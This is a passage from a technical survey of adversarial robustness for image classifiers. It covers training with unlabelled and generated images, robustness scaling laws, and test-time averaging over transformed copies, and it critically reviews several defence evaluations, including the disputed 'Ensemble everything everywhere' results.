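Suppose the first classifier had so few labelled points that it is right only two times in three. Two thirds of the pseudo-labelled points then contribute $\mu$ to the average and one third contribute $-\mu$:

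$$\hat{\theta} = \tfrac{2}{3}\mu - \tfrac{1}{3}\mu + \text{noise} = \tfrac{1}{3}\mu + \text{noise}$$

The estimate points in the right direction but is a third as long. The length doesn't matter, because scaling a linear classifier's weights by a positive number changes none of its decisions. The signal is weaker compared with the noise, but the noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so nine times as many unlabelled points make up for the errors. If 90% of the pseudo-labels are right, the signal is $0.8\mu$, and about 1.6 times as many points are enough. Adding points can make up for the errors as long as the first classifier is better than chance.

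The pseudo-labels depend on the noise. A point may get the pseudo-label +1 partly because its noise pushed it towards that side, so the noise doesn't average out along the direction of the first classifier's weights. It still averages out in the other $d-1$ directions, so the remaining noise does little harm when there are thousands of dimensions.

The final theorem guarantees a robust error of at most 0.1% given enough unlabelled points. It requires 72 times as many unlabelled points as the matching guarantee requires labelled ones. Most of that factor comes from conservative bounds in the proof. A first classifier that is right two times in three needs only a factor of 9, but the proof allows for a signal as weak as $\mu/6$, which raises the factor to 36, and then doubles it to bound the noise. The factor of 72 is the same in every dimension, while the saving in labels grows with the dimension.

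### The gains on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Carmon and colleagues trained a network with 500,000 extra images. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 62.5% under an attack they had tuned against it, compared with 55.4% for TRADES under the same attack. This was a gain of 7.1 points (6.4 under AutoAttack), and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The network that Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika had pretrained on ImageNet was 5.1 points less robust than Carmon and colleagues' network. The true gap may be larger, because an attack with 1,000 random restarts had already reduced the pretrained network's accuracy to 52.9% on a tenth of the test images.

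Carmon and colleagues also measured a gain that doesn't depend on any attack. They used randomised smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image (here 10,000) and the most common label becomes the prediction. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees, up to a small probability of sampling error, that no change within a certain l2 distance can alter the prediction. For l-infinity changes of up to 2/255, a network trained for smoothing with the extra images had a guaranteed accuracy of 63.8%, compared with 58.6% for one trained without them.

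The SVHN house numbers allowed a direct test of whether labels matter, because the dataset comes with 531,000 additional labelled images. Carmon and colleagues removed those labels, replaced them with pseudo-labels, and compared the result with training on the true ones:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled, 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
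| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The extra images added 10.7 points, and using their true labels added only another 0.4. Across all the SVHN tests, including those that measured guaranteed accuracy, the gains ranged from about 4 to 10 points.

Cutout and AutoAugment, two popular ways of distorting the labelled images, improved clean accuracy but, unlike extra real images, added essentially no robustness. Adding real images had diminishing returns, with 100,000 giving roughly half the gain of 500,000.

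### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently arrived at nearly the same method. They tried two ways of using an unlabelled image. With fixed targets, an ordinary classifier supplies a pseudo-label and the network trains on it adversarially, much as in robust self-training. With online targets, the loss only penalises the network for changing its own prediction under attack, so it uses no pseudo-label. This loss is the second term of TRADES. Their best version, UAT++, uses both kinds of target.

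"Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?" kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and hid those of 32,000 others. Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 32.5% with the labelled images alone, 54.1% with UAT++, the paper's method for also training on the unlabelled images, and 55.5% when the network got all the true labels. On SVHN, with 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images, the three figures were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%.

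Uesato and colleagues say that their method captures over 95% of the improvement from true labels. They seem to have divided the method's accuracy by the accuracy with true labels (54.1 by 55.5 is 97.5%), which includes accuracy the baseline already had. Measured as a share of the improvement, UAT++ still recovered about 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. Online targets alone, which use no pseudo-labels, improved robust accuracy by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10.

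They explain this by separating two kinds of error in a robust network. The network of Mądry and colleagues gets about 13% of clean images wrong, and an attack adds another 41 percentage points of error by changing correct predictions. Labels are needed mainly to reduce the first kind of error. Learning to keep predictions stable under attack takes many images, but their labels can be missing or wrong.

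### How good do the pseudo-labels have to be?

Uesato and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by training the labelling classifier on between 500 and 20,000 images, which gave it error rates from 48% down to 7%. The final network's robust accuracy hardly changed as the error rate rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48%, its robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of the best network trained without unlabelled data. Clean accuracy in ordinary self-training was much more sensitive to label errors, falling by almost 0.8 points for each additional point of error.

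Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), who are not the group that proposed TRADES, concluded the opposite in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, that poor pseudo-labels are the main obstacle. They trained small networks with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and treated up to 46,000 other images as unlabelled. In robust self-training, the classifier that assigned the pseudo-labels was right on about 73% of these images. Adding more unlabelled images could not improve it, because it was trained only on the labelled ones.

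Robust co-training improves the pseudo-labels by using two labelling networks that learn from the labelled and unlabelled images together. Training rewards each network for agreeing with the other on unlabelled images, so that one can correct the other's mistakes. Each also trains on adversarial examples computed against the other, which keeps the two from gradually becoming the same network and repeating the same mistakes. Robust co-training raised the share of correct pseudo-labels to between 80% and 90% and improved both the clean and robust accuracy of the final network.

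The two results conflict less than they appear to, because an error rate of 27% is just above the range in which Uesato and colleagues saw little effect. Zhang and colleagues also used much smaller networks and tested only with PGD, so the size of the effect could differ in other settings. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the first classifier mislabels only about 4% of test images (probably more on images from the web), so better labelling can add little. Pseudo-label quality is therefore mostly a problem when there are very few labels. With 8,000 labels and 500,000 unlabelled images, Carmon and colleagues already did better than adversarial training on all 50,000 labelled images.

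### Off-topic images and near-copies

An image that shows none of the classes has no correct pseudo-label. Carmon and colleagues modelled such images in the Gaussian problem as points with noise but no signal. If only a share $\alpha$ of the points is relevant, the number of relevant points needed grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$. With half the points relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant points and four times as many in total. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a set that was only 50% relevant still gave a noticeable gain.

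Uesato and colleagues got much worse results when they added web images to the full CIFAR-10 training set. They kept only images from searches that matched the class names, ranked them by a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence, and took the top 100,000, 200,000 or 500,000. The last column below uses MultiTargeted, a version of PGD considerably stronger than the 20-step attack.

| Method | Network depth | Extra images | Clean | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
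|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 34 | none | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++ | 34 | 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| UAT++ | 34 | 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++ | 34 | 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++ | 106 | 200,000 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points and clean accuracy by 7.5 points, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to off-topic images. Carmon and colleagues gained from a set of the same size and origin. One likely reason is that they selected images with a classifier that had a class for "everything else", whereas a classifier with only the ten CIFAR-10 classes has to put every image into one of them and can do so with high confidence.

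At the same depth, 200,000 extra images appear to add 5.1 points under the 20-step attack but only 0.8 under the stronger one. Most of the 3.7-point improvement that Uesato and colleagues report as their main result appears only with the deeper network. The shallower networks could not fit the larger training set. A deeper network might have helped TRADES too, but the table has no such baseline, so not all of the 3.7 points can be attributed to the extra images.

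Near-copies of test images are a different problem because they raise the score. CIFAR-10 was drawn from the same web collection as the unlabelled images, which may therefore include the test photographs or slightly different versions of them. A network trained on attacked copies of a test image may resist attacks on that image without being more robust in general. Both groups therefore removed images close to the test set. Uesato and colleagues identified them by comparing short numerical summaries of each picture's layout.

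### From collected to generated images

Suitable photographs run out quickly; in the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, quality was already too low at 500,000 images. An image generator can produce as many CIFAR-like images as compute allows, and if it is trained only on the training set, its training data includes no test images. Gowal and colleagues and Rebuffi and colleagues showed in 2021 that large sets of generated images improve adversarial training. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that better-looking images help more, and reached 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

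It is a little surprising that generated images help, since a generator trained on CIFAR-10 has no information beyond the 50,000 photographs the classifier already trains on. They probably help partly by reducing overfitting, which is unusually severe in adversarial training. A network that sees millions of different images has less opportunity to memorise any one of them.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took this approach furthest. Their largest network trained on 500 million samples, 300 million of them unique generated images, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. They mixed in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Another of their networks trained only on generated images and still reached 71.7%.

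That 73.71% was a record in 2024, but the best adversarially trained model that Habibi and colleagues cited in 2026 scored 75.28%. Under the same attack, TRADES scored 53.1% and robust self-training 59.5%. Data accounts for only part of the improvement of more than 20 points since TRADES, because the networks have also become much larger and the training recipes have changed.

### A scaling law for robustness

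To separate these influences, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality, mainly by reducing the number of steps used to generate each image. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. Their seven sets of images had FIDs ranging from 35.54, which is poor, to 1.65.

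They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With $N$ for the number of weights, $D$ for the number of training images and $F$ for the FID, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{r}}{D^{q}} + E\,(1+F)^{s}$$

where the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The third doesn't depend on either, so it is a floor under the loss. Poor images raise both the second term and the floor. For images with an FID of 1.76 the floor is 0.56, and for perfect images it would be 0.48. The formula also predicted the loss accurately for two sets of images that had played no part in the fit.

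Image quality affects how best to use more computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' simplest fit, a researcher with 100 times as much computation and good images should make the network about 13 times larger and the training set about 7 times larger. With the worst images, the network should be 29 times larger and the training set only 3.5 times larger, because more bad images add little.

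The formula suggested that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a network of 79 million weights, less than a third of the size, using no more training compute. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher. This result is cleaner than the record because the gain doesn't come from extra compute.

### Is there a ceiling near 90%?

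Bartoldson and colleagues also used the formula to predict that robust accuracy would level off at around 90% with perfect images and no limit on computation. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Their record network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, roughly a billion times fewer.

A prediction so far beyond the data depends heavily on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas, and all of them describe the existing runs well. The simplest has no floor on the loss, so it can't predict a ceiling. At $10^{25}$ operations, it gives a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for the two that have a floor. The fits support the practical claim that larger budgets alone will bring slow progress much better than they support the figure of 90%.

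Human performance is the other evidence for a ceiling. The record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team tried to classify those same altered images and got about 64% right on average. If they also got every image right that the network did, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

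Some of the altered images no longer match their labels. In one example, AutoAttack changed a picture of a horse so that people disagreed about what it was. Bartoldson and colleagues showed each image to three people and GPT-4, and counted it as valid if at least two of the four named the right class or one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently turned the picture into a convincing image of something else. This happens with highly robust networks because an attack can fool them only by changing features that people also use.

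These results make it likely that the ceiling at 8/255 is below 100%, but they don't establish what it is. Three people from one team are a small sample, and they also misclassified some of the same images before the attack, when their average accuracy was about 25 points higher. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and a few are hard to recognise even without an attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose a revised benchmark that leaves out the invalid images, but it also favours their own network. Leaving those images out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. However, the team looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes, so removing them could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 images it classified correctly may be just as ambiguous. For a fair version, people would need to check every altered image and repeat the check for each network, since an attack produces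 different images for each.

### More data without adversarial training

If more images help adversarial training, they might also make ordinary networks more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 published image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, by testing them on visibly altered pictures. The alterations included shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns, blur and artistic renderings. They did not use the models' gradients and had no perturbation budget.

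Ten times as much training data was associated, on average, with a 3.2-point drop in the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack could make the model misclassify. For ten times as many weights, the drop was 13.4 points. But larger models usually also have larger training sets, and after controlling for model size, the drop for ten times as much data was only 0.46 points. At that rate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the attack success rate by only about 2 points. The selection of images appeared to matter more than their number. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as much data had slightly higher rates.

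These models differ in design and training as well as in data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one factor. It also doesn't apply to small worst-case perturbations. Carmon and colleagues' result for training without attacks is more informative about those. Half a million extra images left an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy, although the same images raised an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by about 7 points.

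### Training on a few unlabelled images after deployment

All the methods so far start with a labelled training set. In *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*, Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) consider a case where that set is no longer available. They start with only an ordinary, non-robust network installed in a new environment, where images may be noisier or have different colours, and some unlabelled images from there. They aim to make the network robust on images of that kind.

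Their method, TgRA, uses two copies of the network. The teacher adjusts its image statistics to the new environment but never trains on attacks. The student learns to match the teacher's prediction on the clean image, both with and without an attack:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Here $g$ is the teacher and $f$ the student. A more direct adaptation of TRADES, called TRADES-U, would replace $g(x)$ with $f(x)$ in the second term, so that the student's predictions under attack have to match its own clean predictions. At the start, however, the student isn't robust, and attacks change its predictions drastically. Training can then reduce the penalty by changing the clean predictions as well, which moves the target. The teacher's predictions don't respond to the attack, so the target stays in place.

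The second term resembles the fixed targets of Uesato and colleagues. The main difference is that the student is trained to match all of the teacher's class probabilities, not just its top class. A comparison with fixed targets would show how much this helps, but Bianchettin and colleagues compare TgRA only with TRADES-U and with methods that use true labels.

The paper's main CIFAR-10 experiment used the CIFAR-10 training set as its "unlabelled" images, with or without added noise, blur and colour changes. The teacher had already learned the labels of these images, so this is an easy test. A second, more realistic experiment used half of the test set (5,000 images) for adaptation and the other half for testing. Robust accuracy is accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

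| Method | True labels | Clean, unchanged images | Robust, unchanged images | Clean, strongest change | Robust, strongest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | Yes | 70.5% | 16.8% | 37.1% | 1.8% |
| TRADES | Yes | 60.3% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 9.2% |
| DKL, a variant of TRADES | Yes | 66.1% | 25.5% | 50.8% | 16.2% |
| TRADES-U | No | 67.8% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 4.5% |
| TgRA | No | 74.4% | 32.3% | 43.6% | 20.3% |

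TgRA had the highest robust accuracy, even compared with methods that used the true labels, which seem to have overfitted badly with only 5,000 images. Some of its lead comes from the settings, because the TgRA results match those for its best $\beta$, 12, while TRADES used 6. With $\beta$ at 6, TgRA scored 28.5% on unchanged images, which reduces its lead over DKL from 6.7 points to 3.0.

Using the small dataset lowered both clean and robust accuracy in any case. With the whole CIFAR-10 training set, TgRA reached about 88% clean and 47% robust accuracy on unchanged images. An ordinary network classifies about 96% of clean images correctly. Adapting on 5,000 images lowers that figure by more than 20 points and gives a robust accuracy of about 32%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is.

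Bianchettin and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which is suitable for testing the finished student and would probably lower these figures somewhat. Collecting training images after deployment also creates a new risk, because an attacker may be able to add harmful images to the set. Bianchettin and colleagues mention earlier work on such attacks but did not test TgRA against them.

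## Averaging predictions over transformed copies of the image

Averaging a trained classifier's predictions over several versions of each image can also make it more robust. With a fixed set of mirrored and shifted copies, this adds about 2 points of robust accuracy to adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, including those that already benefit from pretraining or extra data. Researchers have reported much larger gains with randomly transformed copies, but most shrank or vanished once the attack accounted for the randomness.

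### Mirrored and shifted copies

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, put a short piece of code around a trained classifier $f$. For each image $x$, the code makes $k$ copies using fixed transformations $t_1, \dots, t_k$, runs the classifier once on the original and once on each copy, and averages the class scores:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{k+1}\Big(f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} f(t_i(x))\Big)$$

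The class with the highest average is the prediction.

The transformations are mirroring, cropping, and the two combined. To crop a CIFAR-10 image, the code adds a black border four pixels wide, which makes the image 40 × 40, and cuts out a 32 × 32 window from one of 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions. Pérez and colleagues picked a few of these windows at random during set-up and used the same ones for every image. One of their best sets has eight versions of each image: the original, its mirror image, three crops and three mirrored crops. Classifying an image with this set takes about eight times as much computation as classifying the original alone.

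A simple linear classifier shows why averaging might help. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the score for the correct class is three times the left pixel minus the right one. If both pixels are 1, the score is 2, and an attacker who can change each pixel by $\epsilon$ can lower it by $4\epsilon$. Mirroring the image swaps the pixels, so the average of the two scores is the left pixel plus the right one. This average is still 2, but the attacker can lower it by only $2\epsilon$. Averaging removes the part of the classifier that depends on which way round the image is, which added nothing to the score here but gave the attacker more to exploit. Something similar may happen in deep networks, although they aren't linear.

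### Why AutoAttack is a fair test here

Mirroring and cropping only move pixel values to new positions, so an ordinary backward pass can carry gradients back to the original image. Nothing is random after set-up, so the system is a larger network that always gives the same output for the same input. AutoAttack can therefore attack the whole system directly, without BPDA or EOT.

Pérez and colleagues still looked for signs of gradient masking. They trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES and tested it with and without averaging its predictions over ten versions of each image. Robust accuracy after five steps of APGD was 49.92% without averaging and 52.11% with it. After 100 steps, it was 48.69% and 51.40%, so a longer attack didn't close the gap. Accuracy with averaging fell to 0.01% at a budget of 64/255, as expected if the attack works. In their main tests, Square Attack, which uses no gradients,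 was also weaker than the gradient-based attacks on every model.

They also used randomised smoothing to measure the gain without relying on any attack. They averaged the guaranteed l2 distance over the CIFAR-10 test images, counting misclassified images as zero. At the highest of three noise levels, using the transformed copies increased this average by about 10% for ordinary smoothing and 7% for a version that includes adversarial training.

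### The gains on three datasets

Pérez and colleagues applied the method to seven published CIFAR-10 models and ran AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Model | Main feature | One image | With copies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATES | Attacks get harder during training | 51.46% | 54.17% | 2.71 |
| TRADES | Penalty for changed predictions | 53.11% | 55.49% | 2.38 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Pretraining on ImageNet | 54.92% | 56.43% | 1.51 |
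| MART | More weight on misclassified images | 56.75% | 58.94% | 2.19 |
| HYDRA | Removes less important weights | 57.64% | 60.38% | 2.74 |
| AWP | Also perturbs the weights in training | 60.53% | 61.99% | 1.46 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | Carefully tuned training recipe | 63.29% | 64.55% | 1.26 |

The average gain is 2.04 points. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points in either direction.

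Even the smallest gain, 126 of the 10,000 test images, is unlikely to be due to chance. Both figures come from the same network on the same images. If the two versions differed on 5% of the images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.2 points.

For each model, the table shows the gain from whichever of 13 sets of copies worked best on the test images, and this selection could inflate the gains. The effect seems small, because using the set of eight versions described above for all seven models also gives an average gain of about 2.0 points. Mirroring alone requires no selection, gives an average gain of 1.4 points and only doubles the computation.

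On CIFAR-100, Pérez and colleagues report an average gain of 1.29 points across three models. They list a rise from 28.61% to 29.50% as 1.19 points, but it is 0.89, so the average should be 1.19.

Feature Denoising is an adversarially trained network with extra layers that smooth its internal features. On ImageNet, averaging raised its robust accuracy from 4.23% to 6.44% at the large perturbation budget of 16/255. This is a relative gain of about half, but the network still fails on more than 93% of attacked images. The same network had scored 50.20% under a 30-step PGD attack, so the choice of attack matters far more here than averaging.

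The largest gain came from a network without adversarial training. At the small budget of 2/255, averaging over the copies raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 16.18% to 29.81%. Averaging can't replace adversarial training, though. Even with averaging, a similar network reached only 1.68% on CIFAR-100 at the same budget.

### Does the gain add to pretraining and extra data?

The gain from averaging only partly adds to the gains from other methods. In the table, averaging adds 2.4 points to TRADES, but 1.5 to the model pretrained on ImageNet and 1.3 to the strongest model. The strongest model still gets more than half the gain TRADES gets, and its lead over TRADES shrinks only from 10.2 points to 9.1.

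The gain for the pretrained model is probably a little smaller than the table shows. Its robust accuracy without copies is 54.92% in the table but 55.31% in the appendix, which would reduce the gain to 1.1 points. The appendix figure is more plausible because the strongest single attack left this model at 55.32%, and adding the remaining attacks lowered the other models' accuracy by at most 0.05 points.

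Pérez and colleagues don't state which models used extra unlabelled images. Judging by their clean accuracies, the MART, HYDRA, AWP and Gowal models appear to be the versions that RobustBench lists as trained with extra data. These models gain an average of 1.9 points from averaging predictions over transformed copies, compared with 2.5 for ATES and TRADES. But HYDRA gains the most of all, so training with extra data doesn't seem to prevent a full gain.

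These comparisons can't show how any two ingredients interact, because the models also differ in training method and network design. Testing this would require training the same network with and without extra images, and attacking each version with and without averaging over transformed copies. The same design would work for pretraining.

### Which copies help

Mirroring accounts for most of the gain in robust accuracy. On the TRADES model, it added 1.70 points by itself, while crops alone added between 0.23 and 0.52. Crops alone lowered robust accuracy for some of the other models. With four crops, the ImageNet-pretrained model lost 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.29 on CIFAR-100. Using more crops did not reliably improve the results.

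To find out why, Pérez and colleagues tried all 81 windows on a smaller TRADES model. When they averaged the predictions for one crop and the original image, robust accuracy tended to be highest for windows shifted well towards the edge, though not all the way into the corners. A larger shift gives the classifier a view that differs more from the original, but it also cuts off more of the image.

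Adding a transformed copy can also reduce robust accuracy if the network handles that transformation poorly. Including a blurred copy in the average lowered the TRADES model's robust accuracy by 2.9 to 7.4 points, depending on the blur. Pérez and colleagues also trained a TRADES model without the usual random crops. Its robust accuracy was 48.64% on single images, 47.04% with one crop added and 41.39% with four.

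They conclude that averaging helps only if training used the same transformations, but their appendix contains a counterexample. A TRADES model trained without mirrored images had 46.29% robust accuracy, and adding a mirrored copy at test time raised it to 50.19%. This 3.9-point gain is more than twice the gain for the model trained with mirrored images. A mirrored photograph still looks ordinary, whereas a shifted crop has a black strip along its edge. The benefit may depend on whether the copy resembles the training images, rather than on whether training used that exact transformation.

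A related defence trains a separate network for each transformation. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, studied a version with a pool of 72 transformations. When the transformations were reversible, such as flips, shifts and quarter turns, a PGD attack on one network often fooled the others too and lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average. Ensembles built on irreversible transformations, such as compression and filtering, kept an accuracy of about 50%. But Liao and colleagues tested the irreversible ensembles only with transferred attacks, so a weaker attack may explain part of the difference. Adding more networks of this kind had little effect.

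### Random transformations

With random transformations, the attacker can't know which version of the image the classifier will receive. BaRT (Raff and colleagues, 2019) applies several random changes in a row, such as blurring, noise and colour shifts. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) tested it with five changes per image on four ImageNet classifiers that had no adversarial training. At 4/255, robust accuracy was between 23% and 31% under a PGD attack that ignored the defence. When the attack used BPDA and EOT to account for the defence, robust accuracy fell to between 5% and 11%. The random changes also lowered clean accuracy to between 51% and 74%.

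Guesmi and Shafique argue that such defences fail because the gradients through different random transformations still point in similar directions, so an attacker who averages them gets a useful signal. Their defence, DRIFT, puts four small trainable filters in front of an unchanged classifier and picks one at random each time it runs. Training penalises the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients through each pair of filters, which pushes the gradients towards right angles. DRIFT also trains the filters on images made by attacking the classifier without them.

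They give a mathematical argument that a perturbation computed through one filter will then rarely work through another. But an EOT attack combines the gradients from all four filters. Suppose these gradients have equal length and are all at right angles. In l2, a small step along their sum still raises the loss for every filter, though only half as fast as an equally long step along that filter's own gradient.

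Guesmi and Shafique report robust accuracy of 48% to 57% under PGD with EOT at 4/255, averaging five draws per step. Their appendix shows what happens to one of the four classifiers, ViT-B/16, when the attack uses more draws:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

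At 4/255, the accuracy behind the main claim falls by 19 points when the attack uses 20 draws instead of five, and it was still falling. The result at 1/255 also suggests that the five-draw attack is too weak, because it left accuracy slightly above the 80.48% that the same classifier reached on clean images, although a different selection of test images could also explain that.

If the choice of filter is the only random part, an attacker can compute the exact expected gradient without random draws by averaging the gradients through each of the four filters, which takes four backward passes. Guesmi and Shafique don't report this attack. They report one that adds BPDA, and DRIFT scores higher against it, at 54% to 64%. The filters have usable gradients, so BPDA only replaces those gradients with a cruder approximation, as it did in the first SABRE evaluation.

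### SAFER and attacks that know about it

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) uses randomly transformed copies in a system that keeps updating its weights on the unlabelled images it receives. An attacked image can do extra damage in such a system because it also affects how the system classifies later images.

SAFER makes four randomly transformed copies of each image, each with a blur or another filter that removes fine detail. It compares the network's features for the original and the four copies, drops the version whose features match the others least, and gives more weight to the remaining versions the more closely their features match. It uses the weighted average of their predictions as its answer and for its next update.

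In the main tests of SAFER, the attacker had no access to the system and computed the perturbations on a separate network. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, SAFER raised average accuracy from 27.83% to 79.83% when every image had been attacked at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Most of the gain was possible without the weighting, since plain averaging of the same kinds of copies reached 76.78% and JPEG compression alone reached 75.82%.

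Koziak and Guo then attacked SAFER directly, computing gradients through its random copies. Accuracy on the paintings, which had been 73.10% under transferred PGD and 73.31% under transferred AutoAttack, fell to between 13% and 18% with a single draw per step and to 6% or 7% with eight. Without SAFER, it was 1% or 2%. Plain averaging did about as badly as SAFER's weighted averaging, so they attribute the weakness to the random copies. They conclude that SAFER protects only against transferred attacks. The network had no adversarial training, so these results don't show whether SAFER would make an adversarially trained network more robust.

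### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that combines randomly altered copies of the image with predictions from several layers of a network. It shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds noise, enlarges the copies again and stacks them into a single input, so the network needs only one forward pass. It also applies random shifts and changes to colour and contrast. Small classifiers attached to several layers each give a score for every class.

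A rule called CrossMax combines these scores. It subtracts the highest score within each layer, then the highest remaining score for each class. The released code then returns the third-highest result for each class. Suppose a class's scores from four layers are 0, −0.2, −0.5 and −3 after the subtractions. CrossMax returns −0.5. If an attack raises the −3 to −1, the output is still −0.5, so the gradient doesn't reflect this progress.

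Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 without adversarial training. The higher figures they claimed with adversarial training would have been the best published results.

In November 2024, Jie Zhang and three colleagues reported that an adaptive attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy to almost zero. But *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that their attack had exceeded the budget. It ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the allowed change from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Each round could therefore change a colour value by another 8/255, for a total of up to 160/255. Fort found the error in December 2024, and Zhang's group acknowledged it within days.

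Fort attacked a larger version of the defence than Zhang's group had, and his attack stayed within the budget. The defence kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result Fort called preliminary.

He also argued that some successful attacks had changed what the picture showed. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes. Most people took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the network had. Bartoldson and colleagues found similar cases among attacked CIFAR-10 images, but the lecture test used only two images and limited the possible answers, so it can't show how common such cases are for this defence.

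The corrected evaluation is Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, which also includes results from a second group that had tested the defence independently. They trained the defence with the released code, again without adversarial training, and attacked 100 test images from each dataset at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
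|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of the PGD and APGD attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from computing the perturbations with a plain average instead of CrossMax, which had obscured useful gradients, and then applying them to the real defence. Most of the remaining improvement came from averaging over the random changes and searching for longer.

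The final CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 100 images, but its standard error of about 3 points is far smaller than the 51-point fall from the AutoAttack figure. The defence without adversarial training is therefore far less robust than the early network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. Fort's result on CIFAR-100 is somewhat higher than the corrected one, but the two used different models and attacks, and both are well below the original claim of 48%.

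Zhang and colleagues also show that a simple check would have exposed the weak evaluation. The check retrains the network's last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should then succeed every time, but the original evaluation code succeeded on only 60% of images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also cited as evidence of robustness that attacks on their defence produce patterns resembling the target class. Many robust networks have this property, but so does this defence, which is not very robust.

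To guard against another budget error, Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and use a separate program to test them against the original defence and data.

They could not test the versions with adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those models or the code to train them. Those versions could well be much more robust than 11%, since adversarial training alone would produce that improvement. To measure what the copies and CrossMax add, an evaluator would need to adversarially train the same network with and without them and run an adaptive attack on each version.

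## Optimising or purifying the input before classifying it

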